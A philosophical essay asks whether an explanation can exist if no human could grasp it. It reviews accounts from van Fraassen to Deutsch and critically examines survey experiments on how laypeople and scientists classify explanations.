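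Kitcher and Salmon also give a less artificial case. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of where the stars and planets were, together with astrological theory, might then count as the explanation. Kitcher and Salmon think we should reject the question because science today does not recognise such an influence, but they argue that van Fraassen can't reject it.

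Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, answer that van Fraassen can. In a passage that Kitcher and Salmon quote, he says that a factor is explanatorily relevant only if it is scientifically relevant. Accepted science supplies the list of factors that might matter, and context determines which of them do. Astral influence isn't on the list, so the question about Kennedy is rejected before anyone has to judge an answer. According to Lloyd and Anderson, Kitcher and Salmon took the passage to be only about judging answers, and so missed that it can also be used to reject questions.

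This seems right as a reading of van Fraassen, but Kitcher and Salmon also argue that if he does restrict relevance, he has to admit that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting what people observe, which he wanted to avoid. Lloyd and Anderson think he can avoid it, because "objectively relevant" need only mean "marked as relevant by our scientific theories". They imagine three people looking at a study of smoking and lung cancer. Bill asks why one subject got cancer when the others in the group didn't. Jane accepts a biomedical theory on which smoking matters, and answers that this subject smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick says smoking has nothing to do with it. He may reject Bill's question if he has a scientific theory to support him, but not because a tarot reader told him to.

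The drawback is that relevance now depends on what a community accepts. Lloyd and Anderson accept that people with no scientific grounds for ruling out astral influence should not reject a question about it, and should say that they don't know the answer. A realist will add that the stars had no influence in any century, whatever people then had grounds to think. Lloyd and Anderson reply that this makes no difference to how anyone should ask for, give or judge explanations, since we have only our current theories to go by. They may be right about practice, but it is natural to say that a past community was wrong about what explained something, and this account makes it hard to say what the mistake was.

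Either way, the limits on relevance come from science or the world, not from what people find easy. Human ability may still matter indirectly, because people can accept a theory only if they can state it and work with it. The account of the fifty-molecule cell is too long to follow, but its concepts come from ordinary chemistry, so it can count as relevant under accepted science. An answer that depended on concepts no human had could not count as relevant under any theory humans accept. So a version of van Fraassen's account that defines relevance by the science of the people asking allows explanations that are too long for us to follow, but perhaps not ones whose concepts we cannot grasp.

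### Explaining as something people do

Van Fraassen distinguishes saying that Newton's theory explains the tides from using the theory to explain them. Peter Achinstein starts with the second. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), he treats explaining as an act a speaker performs to make something understandable. Potochnik reports that, for Achinstein, whether something is a good explanation depends on both the explainer and the audience.

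The speaker need not succeed, so Craver's teacher was still explaining when his students paid no attention. But the speaker must intend to make something understandable, and it is hard to intend what you are sure can't happen. If I give you the full list of reactions in the cell, knowing that no one could follow it, I can hardly be trying to make the cell understandable to you, though I might be giving you evidence or keeping a record. If I wrongly believe that you can follow the list, I can have that intention, and then I seem to be explaining. So this view rules out an explanation that no one can grasp only when the speaker knows that no one can grasp it. That is reasonable for the act of explaining, but it does not show whether the list itself explains anything.

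Henk de Regt's account of intelligibility depends on what scientists can do. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) proposed a general criterion for intelligibility and said that which theories meet it depends on context and can change over time. De Regt's later book gives a version for the quantitative physical sciences. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences, in qualitative terms, without doing exact calculations. For instance, someone with some practice in picturing a gas as a crowd of molecules hitting the walls of a sealed box can see without equations that heating the gas will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit harder and more often.

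De Regt argues that science aims at correct explanations, and that scientists can construct these only with theories they know how to use. A review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how he applies this to nearly three centuries of physics. Theories that people could visualise, or that described a mechanism, were easier to use in some periods but not in all, so he doesn't require either quality. Whether scientists can use a theory depends on how well its qualities suit their skills.

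It is less clear that de Regt's criterion rules out ungraspable explanations. It applies to theories, and an intelligible theory can have consequences that nobody can follow. Chemists can predict roughly what many reactions will do without calculating, but they may not be able to do this for fifty reactions at once. De Regt says that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. The reviewer complains that "based on" is unclear, and whether scientists understand the cell depends on what it means. If the explanation only has to follow from the theory, then scientists understand the cell as soon as such an explanation exists, which is absurd. If scientists have to be able to construct the explanation and work with it, they don't understand the cell. But someone like Craver could accept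 this conclusion about understanding and still say that the cell has an explanation. According to the reviewer, de Regt sometimes seems to want his criterion to settle what counts as an explanation too, although it isn't obvious that he needs it to.

The reviewer also worries about just-so stories, which are invented accounts of how something came about. Such a story can be clear, consistent and compatible with the evidence without being true. If an explanation only had to be intelligible and fit what people have observed, these stories would qualify, which is one reason most ability-relative accounts need a further condition about the world.

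### Which comes first

Potochnik accepts a condition of that kind. She agrees that an explanation must depict what is responsible for the thing it explains, but she disagrees with Craver and Strevens about the role of communication. Craver called communication "downstream" of the question of what explains what, and Strevens compared it to the way the atmosphere distorts starlight. Potochnik thinks it comes before that question, because nobody can say which facts explain something until they know what the audience wants to understand.

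Her main example is the vampire bat. When the bats return from a night's hunting, those that have fed regurgitate some blood for those that haven't. Explaining why bats share food involves the evolution of cooperation, while explaining why they regurgitate blood involves their anatomy. The explanation also depends on what the behavior is contrasted with. Why they share selectively rather than not at all is a different question from why they share selectively rather than with everyone, and the answer to the second question may have to do with which bats groom each other.

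So far a defender of an objective account can agree, by saying that people choose the explanandum and the contrast, and facts about the world then determine what explains it. Potochnik next keeps both fixed. Suppose two groups of biologists ask why vampire bats share selectively rather than not sharing. One group wants to know how natural selection favoured the habit. Gerald Wilkinson proposed in 1984 that a bat that fails to feed is so likely to starve that bats do better if they share and others share with them in turn. The other group wants to know how the habit passes from one generation to the next, perhaps through genes or through young bats learning from the adults that raised them. Each answer explains the sharing, but Potochnik calls each a "non-explanation" for the group that asked the other question.

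She also resists the idea, which she finds in Lewis, that the real explanation includes everything and each group just takes the part it needs. Sharing would benefit the bats in the same way whether they inherited the habit or learned it. But if biologists interested in selection also get a detailed account of inheritance, they may think the benefit depends on those details. Potochnik therefore thinks the longer account misrepresents what the benefit depends on, and isn't just too long. That seems too strong, because a careful author could put the two parts under separate headings and state what each depends on. But she is right that adding true facts about the causes can mislead people about which of them matter for a given question.

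All of this supports interest-relativity, but the bat example doesn't show that an explanation has to be understandable to anyone, since both groups of biologists could follow either answer. Potochnik goes on to say that "explanations must be comprehendible by humans", but she argues for that differently. Philosophers have traditionally held that people come to understand things through explanations. Yet Hempel described explanations as logical deductions, and Strevens said that a full explanation would describe the relevant causes in terms of fundamental physics. Potochnik thinks both accounts describe something very different from what makes people understand.

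Potochnik supports this with Laplace's demon, an imaginary creature that knows the complete state and laws of the universe and can work out everything that has happened or will happen. She quotes Heather Douglas, who argued that explanations are valuable to us because we are not such demons. We have finite minds, and explanations organise a complicated world so that we can cope with it. If so, an explanation that nobody can understand does not serve its purpose.

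This is probably the strongest argument for ability-relativity, and it is hard to dismiss. An objective account makes it hard to see why anyone should want explanations in particular, rather than just more facts. But the argument establishes what explanations are good for, and a thing can be useless for its usual purpose and still be that kind of thing. A medicine that no patient can keep down is useless as a treatment, but we might still call it a medicine. We might also say that it was never a medicine, only a chemical with interesting properties. The word "medicine" can be used either way, and the same may be true of "explanation".

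### A solvent that never dissolves anything

Potochnik writes that there is no explanation unless something is "at least potentially" explained. Without that qualification, ability-relativity would imply that explanations come and go with the people who can follow them, which seems silly. Suppose only one elderly mathematician can follow an explanation she has written in a notebook, and she dies on Monday night. If an explanation has to actually make sense to somebody, the notebook contained one on Monday but doesn't on Tuesday, although the writing and the facts it describes are the same. If a student works through the notebook ten years later, it contains an explanation again.

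In *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues suggest that an explanation must be able to make an event intelligible, even if it never does so. Similarly, a liquid that can dissolve salt is a solvent of salt even if nobody ever puts salt in it. They offer this view as a hypothesis about what scientists are willing to call an explanation, but a philosopher can also adopt it as an account of what explanations are.

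On this view, the notebook still contains an explanation after the mathematician dies, because it would make sense to someone with the right training. For the same reason, a library could still be full of explanations if everyone died, just as water would still be able to dissolve salt if there were no salt left.

The view does exclude descriptions that could never make sense to anyone. A liquid isn't a solvent of salt if something about it prevents it from ever dissolving salt. Braverman and colleagues say that a description likewise lacks the capacity to make sense if it is too complex for anyone ever to comprehend, or if it refers to things, such as extra dimensions, in a way that nobody could ever comprehend. They exclude such a description even if it is true, and on this point they disagree with Craver.

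A defender of the capacity view has to specify how much training, time and equipment the reader gets, because what a description can make intelligible depends on these, just as how much sugar water can dissolve depends on its temperature. The understanding also has to come from what the description states. A nonsense rhyme might jog a chemist's memory so that she suddenly sees why a reaction failed, but the rhyme wouldn't explain the failure.

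A description that can make sense to someone isn't necessarily a valid explanation, either. Ptolemy's astronomy made sense of the way planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, but it was false. Braverman and colleagues suspect that a description can count as an explanation even if it gives only a possible way for something to have happened. Anyone who finds this too generous can require truth as well. The view then differs from an objective account only over true descriptions that could never make sense to the beings in question, so how much the two differ depends on which beings those are.

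### Why stop at humans?

Braverman and colleagues ask to whom an explanation must make sense. Scientists have colleagues who are cleverer than they are, so they are unlikely to insist that it make sense to everyone. They might insist that it make sense to beings basically like themselves, or they might be satisfied if some sentient being could understand it, even one whose thinking was completely alien to ours.

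If an explanation need only make sense to some possible mind, the requirement hardly excludes anything, because some possible mind could keep track of the whole cell. An ability-relative account this permissive is very close to Hu's version of Hempel's account, on which a good explanation is one that ideal scientists would understand.

Limiting the requirement to human understanding gives it substance, but the limit looks arbitrary. People differ a lot in what they can follow, and the upper end of that range has no special significance. Suppose a child is born who can keep track of fifty interacting molecules in a cell. Her birth, like a drug that doubled everyone's memory, would turn many descriptions into explanations, unless they already were explanations because some human could in principle have followed them. Now suppose she comes from another planet, where everyone has a memory like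 hers and children learn about such cells at school. It would be strange to insist that their teachers are not explaining how the cells work.

Douglas's point about finite minds doesn't help much here, because the people on that planet have finite minds too. They would need explanations for the same reason we do, though they could follow longer ones. Her argument gives us a reason to tie explanation to beings with limited minds, but not to humans in particular.

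A better reason for stopping at humans is that we know how to tell whether an account has made sense to a person. We can give them a new case and see what they do with it. With a creature whose thinking was utterly unlike ours, we might not know what would count as making sense. That is a good reason to be careful about claiming that such a creature has an explanation, but not to conclude that it can't have one.

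Explanation could instead be relative to an audience, so that the same account explains something to some people and not to others. People call a mushroom edible when humans can eat it, which is reasonable as long as nobody concludes that sheep can't eat grass. Similarly, water is a solvent of salt but not of gold, and a chemist who knows this doesn't need to ask whether water is really a solvent. If "explains" works the same way, the full account of the cell explains its behaviour to anyone who can keep track of fifty kinds of molecule, but not to us. Someone who thinks explanation is objective will reply that whether the account correctly states what the cell's behaviour depends on is the same for both audiences. A philosopher who holds the ability-relative view can agree with that and still decline to call the account an explanation until someone specifies the audience.

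## What people call an explanation when nobody can follow it

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what it is natural to say. Craver expects his readers to agree that some phenomena have explanations even though nobody will ever understand them, and many of his colleagues do agree. *Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned by lay and scientific case classifications* (Waskan, Harmon and colleagues, 2014) describes a meeting of philosophers who study mechanisms, where someone asked whether a computer simulation too complex to understand could still be an explanation. Only one of about forty people defended the need for understanding. But philosophers who have read one another's work for years may not use the word "explanation" as other people do.

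### Dr. Nikro's web page

Braverman and colleagues tested this on 297 online workers in the United States. Each participant read three short stories about a scientific account of how life, experiences of colour, or gamma-ray bursts (flashes of very high-energy radiation from space) come about. In one story, a gifted scientist, Dr. Nikro, works out how the brain produces experiences of colour and posts his calculations on a web page that hardly anyone visits. The calculations fit accepted theories and mention only ordinary things like membranes and firing nerve cells. Nikro comes to understand how the experiences arise, as would any specialist who studied the page. Participants then rated, from −3 to +3, how far they agreed that the account was an explanation. The researchers asked separately whether it was a good or satisfying one, so that people wouldn't confuse the questions.

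In other stories, no human could follow the account, but beings with better memory and attention or the ability to think in extra dimensions might. In a third group, nobody could follow it, because it was too complex or referred to properties too exotic to comprehend. The researchers also varied whether the accounts that people understood were accurate, possibly accurate, or eventually shown to be false.

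After removing 38 repeat entries, the researchers had 259 participants. They also discarded a participant's rating of a story if the participant got most of the comprehension questions about it wrong, which left 683 ratings. They counted anyone who had taken five or more college science courses as "high-science" and everyone else as "low-science". The average ratings were:

| Who could follow the account | Low-science | High-science |
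|---|---|---|
| The story's scientists (accurate account) | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| The story's scientists (possibly accurate) | 1.31 | 0.97 |
| The story's scientists (possible, but shown to be false) | −0.14 | 0.09 |
| Only beings with more memory and attention | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Only beings who think in extra dimensions | −0.24 | −0.36 |
| Nobody (text too complex) | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| Nobody (simulation too complex) | −0.61 | −0.37 |
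| Nobody (text about exotic properties) | −0.86 | −1.10 |

The two groups look alike, but the statistical tests came out differently. Because the researchers made eighteen comparisons, some of which might show a difference by chance, they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0027, instead of the usual 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the conditions didn't really differ.)

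In every reported comparison about intelligibility, the low-science group rated the less intelligible accounts lower. Participants rated all three kinds of account that nobody could follow lower than the accurate account that the scientists understood. They also rated the accounts that only cognitively superior beings could follow lower than the possibly accurate account.

In the high-science group, only the difference between the accurate account and the text about exotic properties met the study's threshold for significance. The text that was too complex for anyone and the account for extra-dimensional thinkers narrowly missed it (both p = 0.004). The simulation (p = 0.028) and the account for beings with more memory (p = 0.16) missed by more. Braverman and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that both groups were significantly less inclined to accept an account that nobody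 could follow, whether because of complexity or exotic content. By their own threshold, the high-science results don't support the claim about complexity.

The results also don't show that complexity made no difference. The high-science group gave only 26 ratings of the accurate account and 22 of the too-complex text. A gap of 1.5 points between them would easily have been statistically significant, but a smaller difference could have been missed. The same caution applies to the researchers' suggestion that an explanation needn't be accurate. The low-science group rated false accounts clearly lower than accurate ones. The high-science group's average also fell, from 0.77 to 0.09, but with so few ratings the drop wasn't statistically significant.

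The word "necessary" in the paper's title is also too strong. If everyone thought an explanation had to be intelligible to someone, ratings of the accounts that nobody could follow should have been close to −3. The averages were mostly between −0.4 and −1.1, and the ratings varied so much that some participants must have agreed that these accounts were explanations. People seem to hold the weaker view that intelligibility counts for something.

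The comparison between the text meant for beings with more memory and the text too complex for anyone is especially relevant here. No human could follow either, so a difference between their ratings would suggest that people care about possible minds as well as human ones. The researchers didn't test this difference. A rough calculation from their averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the high-science group and 0.02 for the low-science group, both well above 0.0027. The averages hint that a possible non-human reader raises a text's ratings, but they don't establish it.

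### A model nobody has understood yet

Braverman and colleagues admit that people with five college science courses may not judge as professional scientists do. Waskan and his four co-authors, all of whom had worked on that study, later tested professionals too.

Their first experiment with the general public used three versions of a story about a scientist who builds a model of what causes gamma-ray bursts. In the first, the scientist comes to understand the bursts by using the model. In the second, nobody has understood them yet, but a competent scientist could do so by examining the model. In the third, the model is too complex for anyone to understand the bursts through it, though it has other virtues, such as predicting well. Participants were significantly more willing to call the model an explanation when someone had understood the bursts than in either of the other versions.

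Later experiments approached the question indirectly. Participants read a more complicated story about a Dr. Brown and his computer model of a type of star. The story did not explicitly call the model an explanation. Participants then chose from a list the claims that were likely to be true, given what they had read. One claim was that Dr. Brown's paper and model provided an explanation of why these stars produce gamma-ray bursts. Readers who already thought of the model as an explanation should have been likely to choose it. Both laypeople and professional scientists chose this claim less often in versions of the story where nobody had yet understood the bursts, or nobody ever could, than in the version where Dr. Brown had understood them.

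The earlier experiment was designed to test the capacity view, which requires only that somebody could understand an explanation. From this result, Waskan and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that scientists and laypeople require an explanation to actually make something intelligible. Taken literally, that means Dr. Brown's model became an explanation when he made sense of it, even though its code hadn't changed.

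Some participants may have missed the difference between "could" and "never could". In the first experiment's comprehension check, 85 per cent of those who read that the scientist had understood the bursts said the material was simple enough for other scientists to follow. Of those who read that nobody could ever follow it, 82 per cent correctly said it was too complex. But of those who read that nobody had followed it yet, only 58 per cent said it was simple enough, and 27 per cent said it was too complex. Waskan and colleagues think this last group generally grasped that someone could understand the model. Still, more than a quarter seem to have thought they were rating something nobody could follow, which would lower the group's average even if everyone in it held the capacity view.

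Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, raise a different worry, that participants may have been responding to a pattern in the model and not to anyone's understanding of it. In the version where Dr. Brown succeeds, he spends a year on the simulations and finally detects some "high-level (coarse-grained) structures and behavioral patterns", which let him see why they all end in the same way. In the version where nobody has succeeded yet, participants are told that it is only a matter of time before someone deciphers the relevant variables. A defender of an objective account could then say that a simulation with a simple pattern is a better explanation for the same reason that the shape of Putnam's peg is a better explanation than a list of its atoms.

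The worry is more convincing for the model that nobody could ever understand than for the one that somebody soon would, because a pattern that someone will soon find is presumably there already. Waskan and colleagues also tried to keep the models otherwise equal by giving them all the same objective virtues, such as robust prediction.

One study suggests that people don't dislike complicated explanations in general. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes how Zemla and colleagues asked people to rate explanations from "Explain Like I'm 5", an online forum for explaining things simply, and found no preference for the simpler ones. But people wrote those explanations for readers to follow, and raters may respond differently to one that is too complex for anyone to understand.

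### The vice-president's explanation

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo ran three experiments using explanations simple enough for readers to see everything in them. They began with a finding by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. When a businessman starts a programme for profit, without caring how it affects the environment, people tend to say that he harmed the environment intentionally if he knew the programme would harm it. If he knew it would help, they tend to say that he didn't help intentionally. One theory is that breaking a norm reveals more about a person's mind than keeping to it. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo reasoned that if breaking a norm also affects whether people call something an explanation, people must be taking somebody's mental state into account.

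The first experiment found that when a programme breaks a norm, people are more willing to say that a company chairman "understood" what it would do. In the second, 292 participants read that a vice-president had briefly told the chairman how a new programme would cause a side effect, which either did or didn't break an industry norm. Participants agreed slightly more that the vice-president had offered an explanation when the side effect broke the norm (5.80 against 5.46 on a scale from 1 to 7). They weren't significantly more likely to think that a faulty audio recorder had captured his words, so breaking the norm didn't just raise every rating.

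In the third experiment, 382 participants read stories that stated whether each man understood why the programme would harm the environment. The vice-president always gave the same description, that increased production would raise carbon emissions by 25 per cent. Average agreement that he had offered an explanation was 5.70 when both men understood and 3.08 when neither did. Breaking the norm no longer made a significant difference overall, which suggests that it had affected earlier judgments by changing what participants thought the men understood.

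Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo call much of this a conceptual replication of Waskan and colleagues' work, meaning that it tests a similar idea by other methods. It is good evidence that understanding affects how people use the word "explanation", but weaker evidence about accounts that nobody can follow, because anyone reading the story can follow the vice-president's description even if he can't. The question was also about what he offered the chairman, which is close to the communicative sense of "explanation", where even Craver expects the audience to matter. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo anticipated part of this objection in a further study with more than 1,200 participants, half of whom judged whether what the vice-president said "amounted to an explanation". The norm had a similar effect with that wording, but this study didn't repeat the test in which the stories stated who understood.

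The vice-president's understanding made more difference than the chairman's. Average agreement was 5.26 when the vice-president understood and 3.50 when he didn't, compared with 4.83 and 3.89 for the chairman. Theories that connect explaining with an audience's understanding would predict the reverse. Perhaps people take a speaker's understanding as evidence that he has said something worth calling an explanation. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo consider a similar possibility and argue against it using statistics from their second experiment, but they grant that it is consistent with the effect of stating who understood.

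### Can a survey settle it?

Waskan and colleagues address an argument made by some philosophers, who say everyone accepts that a vast simulation can be an explanation even if nobody can understand it, and infer that explanation doesn't require understanding. This argument relies on a claim about how people use the word "explanation", and the experiments are evidence against that claim. Craver can no longer assume that people outside philosophy will find his sentence about unknowable explanations natural.

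Trout has other arguments, though, such as the one from the limits of human memory, and a survey doesn't affect them. He could even welcome the results, because if he is right about the feeling of understanding, people will hesitate to call an account an explanation when they hear that nobody understands it. Their hesitation won't show that the account fails to explain.

More recent evidence suggests that people judge intelligibility badly. *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025), in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, reports experiments on technical language by Lombrozo and a doctoral student. Jargon made explanations harder to understand, but it could also make an empty explanation seem more understandable at first by hiding its circular reasoning. This supports Trout's distrust of the feeling of understanding. It doesn't quite answer Waskan and colleagues, because their stories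 stated whether scientists actually understood, not whether they felt they did.

A defender of an objective account could also return to Hempel's comparison with proof, and argue that logicians wouldn't change their definition of proof if a survey found that most people won't call an argument a proof unless somebody can follow it. But philosophers have no agreed definition of explanation to keep, as logicians do of proof. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo argue that anyone clarifying a concept must eventually take account of how people use the word, or risk clarifying a different concept. This seems right, and it gives the results with professional scientists some weight, since philosophers of science claim to be describing what scientists do. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo accept that their data can't show how people ought to classify explanations.

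The word "explanation" may also stand for more than one concept. Waskan (2011), in *Intelligibility and the CAPE*, distinguishes descriptive, objective and psychological concepts of explanation, and complains that opponents of psychology exploit the ambiguity. But it also limits what his later experiments can show, because a participant who refuses to call a model an explanation may have only the psychological concept in mind. Participants found the models equally plausible whether or not anyone could understand them, so they could doubt that Dr. Brown's model was an explanation without doubting its claims about the stars.

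## Whether there could be an explanation no human can grasp

Dr. Brown's model of gamma-ray bursts is fictional, and nobody has yet shown that any real explanation is beyond the understanding of every human. If every explanation could be understood by some human, then an objective account of explanation and the view that an explanation must be able to make sense to some human would accept the same explanations as valid. They would disagree only about why those explanations are valid.

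Unimportant examples are easy to find, such as the list of atoms in Putnam's peg. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) discusses the possibility that alien scientists with very different minds would represent the world in ways we couldn't understand. He points out that this wouldn't put any part of the world out of our reach, because we might represent the same part in our own way. The two sides would still disagree about the aliens' explanations, but we would lose little by being unable to follow them. It would be more serious if something had valid explanations and all of them were beyond us.

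### Monkeys, bats and nine-year-olds

McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. McGinn thinks humans are likewise closed to whatever natural property of the brain makes it conscious. He is sure that some theory explains how consciousness depends on the brain, just as there must be some natural account of how life came from inorganic matter, whether or not anyone can know it. He doubts only that creatures like us can understand the theory.

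One of his arguments starts from the claim that we can't form the concept of a kind of experience unless we have experiences of that kind. A man born blind can't grasp what it is to see red, and we can't conceive of what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes. A full theory of how brains produce experiences would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences. We could hardly understand that explanation without the concept of those experiences, because the concept occurs in it. So if we understood the theory, we would have a concept that he thinks we can't have.

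Unlike the length of a chess line, this obstacle couldn't be overcome with extra memory. The weak step is the claim that the theory has to contain the bat's own concept. A woman blind from birth can learn which wavelengths people see as red, and what damage to the eye would stop them telling red from green. She lacks something, but it isn't obviously the explanation. McGinn notes that Thomas Nagel was more hopeful, and speculated about an "objective phenomenology" that would make conscious states easier to analyse in physical terms.

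McGinn admits that the long failure to solve the problem is suggestive but scarcely conclusive. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, goes further, saying that the closure thesis offers an intuition rather than a proper argument, as McGinn acknowledges. The thesis also assumes the objective view, since on an ability-relative view consciousness might have a cause but no explanation for us.

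Nagel's own argument, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), starts from people rather than animals. Someone whose mental age stays at nine will never understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. Nagel imagines a whole species like that, with a language that we could translate into part of ours. We would know some truths that they couldn't conceive of. If we had never existed, Maxwell's equations would still hold, although nobody could conceive of them. A philosopher of that species who suspected that some truths were beyond all of them would be right. Nagel thinks that some truths are probably beyond all of us in the same way.

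This seems to show that the idea is coherent, at least for a species other than ours. It doesn't show that ordinary human adults are limited in the same way. The nine-year-olds lack something that other people have, and the argument extends to us only if we also lack something. Perhaps limits of this kind stop at a certain level of ability, and we are above it.

### Could we recognise a concept that we can't translate?

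Nagel was writing partly against Donald Davidson, who had argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we can't make sense of a set of concepts that we could never translate into our own. If Davidson is right, it is hard to make sense of an explanation no human could grasp. An explanation, understood as a description, has to be in some language, and we would have no reason to call something a language if we could never translate it.

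Davidson argues that calling a sentence "true but untranslatable" tells us nothing. We know what it is for a German sentence to be true because we can pair it with a condition we understand: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. On his view, our grasp of truth in another language depends on such pairings, which amount to translation. If visitors from space made noises at one another that nobody could translate, we couldn't give any pairings for them, so we wouldn't know what we meant by calling the noises true sentences.

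That argument is about total failure of translation. Davidson reaches a weaker conclusion about partial failure. He argues that to interpret anyone, we have to assume that they are right about most things by our own standards. If some stretch of their talk still makes no sense to us, nothing requires us to say that they have a concept we lack rather than a belief we find strange. That may be so, but it is a point about how to describe the untranslated stretch, and it doesn't show that there can't be one.

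Translation would partly fail for Nagel's nine-year-olds, who could translate what we say about bread, rain and quarrels, but not what we say about Maxwell's equations. They would still have good evidence that we meant something by the equations, because the radios we built using the equations would work. Chess players are in a similar position with AlphaZero. They know what the pieces are, what counts as winning and that the program plays very well. Even if they have no word for what an intermediate quantity in its calculations represents, they can change that quantity and see the play get worse.

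Davidson also considers whether we could learn of an untranslatable language through an intermediary. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He answers that if a Saturnian seemed to be telling us this, we would have to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly. That is true, but the Saturnian might still be right. Davidson's argument makes it hard to be sure that we have met a concept nobody could translate into human terms, but it doesn't rule out that such a concept exists in a mind or machine we otherwise understand fairly well.

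### Doing the arithmetic by hand

David Deutsch denies that we could be like the nine-year-olds. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to create and understand any explanation that any mind could. He compares us to universal computers. A simple adding machine can do only a few jobs, but a universal computer can do whatever any other computer can, given the right program and enough memory and time. Universal computers differ in speed and memory but not in what they can compute, and Deutsch thinks human minds are universal in a similar way. Aliens might think faster than we do or remember more, but we could make up the difference with machines. He considers the idea that they could understand something we couldn't, even with such help, little better than belief in the supernatural.

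Computational universality applies to people. Alan Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, who can carry out any computation given enough paper and time. One can estimate how long a person would take to carry out a neural network's computation this way.

OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights. Producing one token (a word or a piece of a word) takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, leaving out some smaller calculations and the work of processing a long prompt. Suppose a woman calculating by hand to three digits needs a minute to do the multiplication and addition for each weight. If she works forty hours a week for fifty weeks a year, she gets through 120,000 weights a year, so one token would take her about 1.5 million years. With the smallest version of GPT-2, an earlier model with 124 million weights,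 one token would take her about a thousand years. In a forty-year career, she could produce one token from a network of 4.8 million weights.

Suppose she lives long enough to finish computing GPT-3's token, and it is "Paris". She has carried out every step that led to it, and her notes are a correct account of why the network produced that word. But carrying out the steps has not given her a grasp of them. She could have done all the sums without learning that they had anything to do with France, and she would have to start again to find out how a slightly different prompt would change the result.

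Deutsch doesn't equate following steps with understanding, so he needs a second kind of universality, for explanations, which computational universality doesn't establish. Suppose an alien understands a theory that baffles us. Computational universality implies that a person with enough paper could simulate the alien's brain. The simulated alien would perhaps understand the theory, but the person doing the calculations need not. Deutsch could reply that she could ask the simulated alien to teach her, but whether she could learn the theory is what is in dispute.

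He could also let her add to her own brain until she can follow the alien. With no limit on the additions, his claim becomes hard to deny but much less interesting, because a monkey with enough added to its brain could presumably understand electrons.

### Notebooks, notation and colleagues

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, are more cautious. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that humans, having evolved among slow objects in weak gravity, would never understand curved space-time. Human biology has hardly changed since, but people now understand curved space-time because they invented mathematics and instruments and pooled their efforts. Boudry and colleagues think that those who believe in permanent mysteries make the same mistake as the aliens, by considering only what a single brain can do without help.

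Boudry and colleagues also put the burden of proof on anyone who says that a problem is forever beyond us. That person should show that no possible combination of tools, including tools nobody has invented yet, would bring us closer to a solution. McGinn would need to know a good deal about consciousness to show that, and on his own view he can't. If there is a limit, they expect each step to take more effort than the last, but with no point at which progress has to stop.

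This is a good reply to McGinn's confidence, but as they acknowledge, it leaves open the possibility of an explanation no human can grasp. A swamp may also be enough to keep an explanation out of reach. They suggest that human thought may be extensible like a universal computer, which is limited only by tasks that demand infinite resources. But 1.5 million years is a finite time, and it is still more than anyone has.

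Tools can also help people to get a theory without helping them to grasp it. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, rely on this in an earlier argument against McGinn. McGinn infers from our bewilderment about the mind and the brain that the true theory is out of reach. They object that bewilderment shows at most that we couldn't grasp the theory if we had it. Scientists might still find it, test it and use it. This objection is fair, but it supports the view that an ungraspable explanation is possible, since people could then have a true theory that none of them could ever grasp. The endgame table may be an example.

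Their other examples are less convincing, because they often treat grasping a theory as having an intuitive feel for it. Nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, the way they can picture a cube. But you can make one by taking two cubes and joining each corner of one to the matching corner of the other. It therefore has 16 corners, eight from each cube, and 32 edges, twelve from each cube plus the eight that join them. The same step gives the five-dimensional version 32 corners and 80 edges. Someone who can work this out has understood the construction and applied it to a new case, even if they can't picture the result. Similarly, Boudry and colleagues report that experts in quantum mechanics often know what sort of result to expect before they calculate it, which is close to de Regt's test for an intelligible theory.

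Sometimes an account is unmanageable only because of the language it is in. For a fixed system of axioms for arithmetic, a method due to Kurt Gödel produces a sentence that amounts to "This sentence has no proof in this system with fewer than a googol symbols", where a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. If the sentence had a proof that short, it would be false, and the system could also disprove it by a finite check. So if the axioms are consistent, the sentence is true. It also has a proof in the system, which consists of listing every shorter string of symbols and checking that none of them proves it. But every proof of the sentence in the system has at least a googol symbols, too many for anyone to read, even though an argument from outside the system shows in a few lines why the sentence is true.

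This supports Boudry and colleagues, because people often do find a better language. But it doesn't guarantee that one exists for the 549-move win or for any other case.

### Can a group understand what none of its members does?

Boudry and colleagues rely heavily on division of labour. They say that probably no single scientist understands all the details behind the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle, at a giant collider, but that the scientific community does. They cite Daniel Dennett, who thinks it is mere prejudice to suppose that only individuals can understand things.

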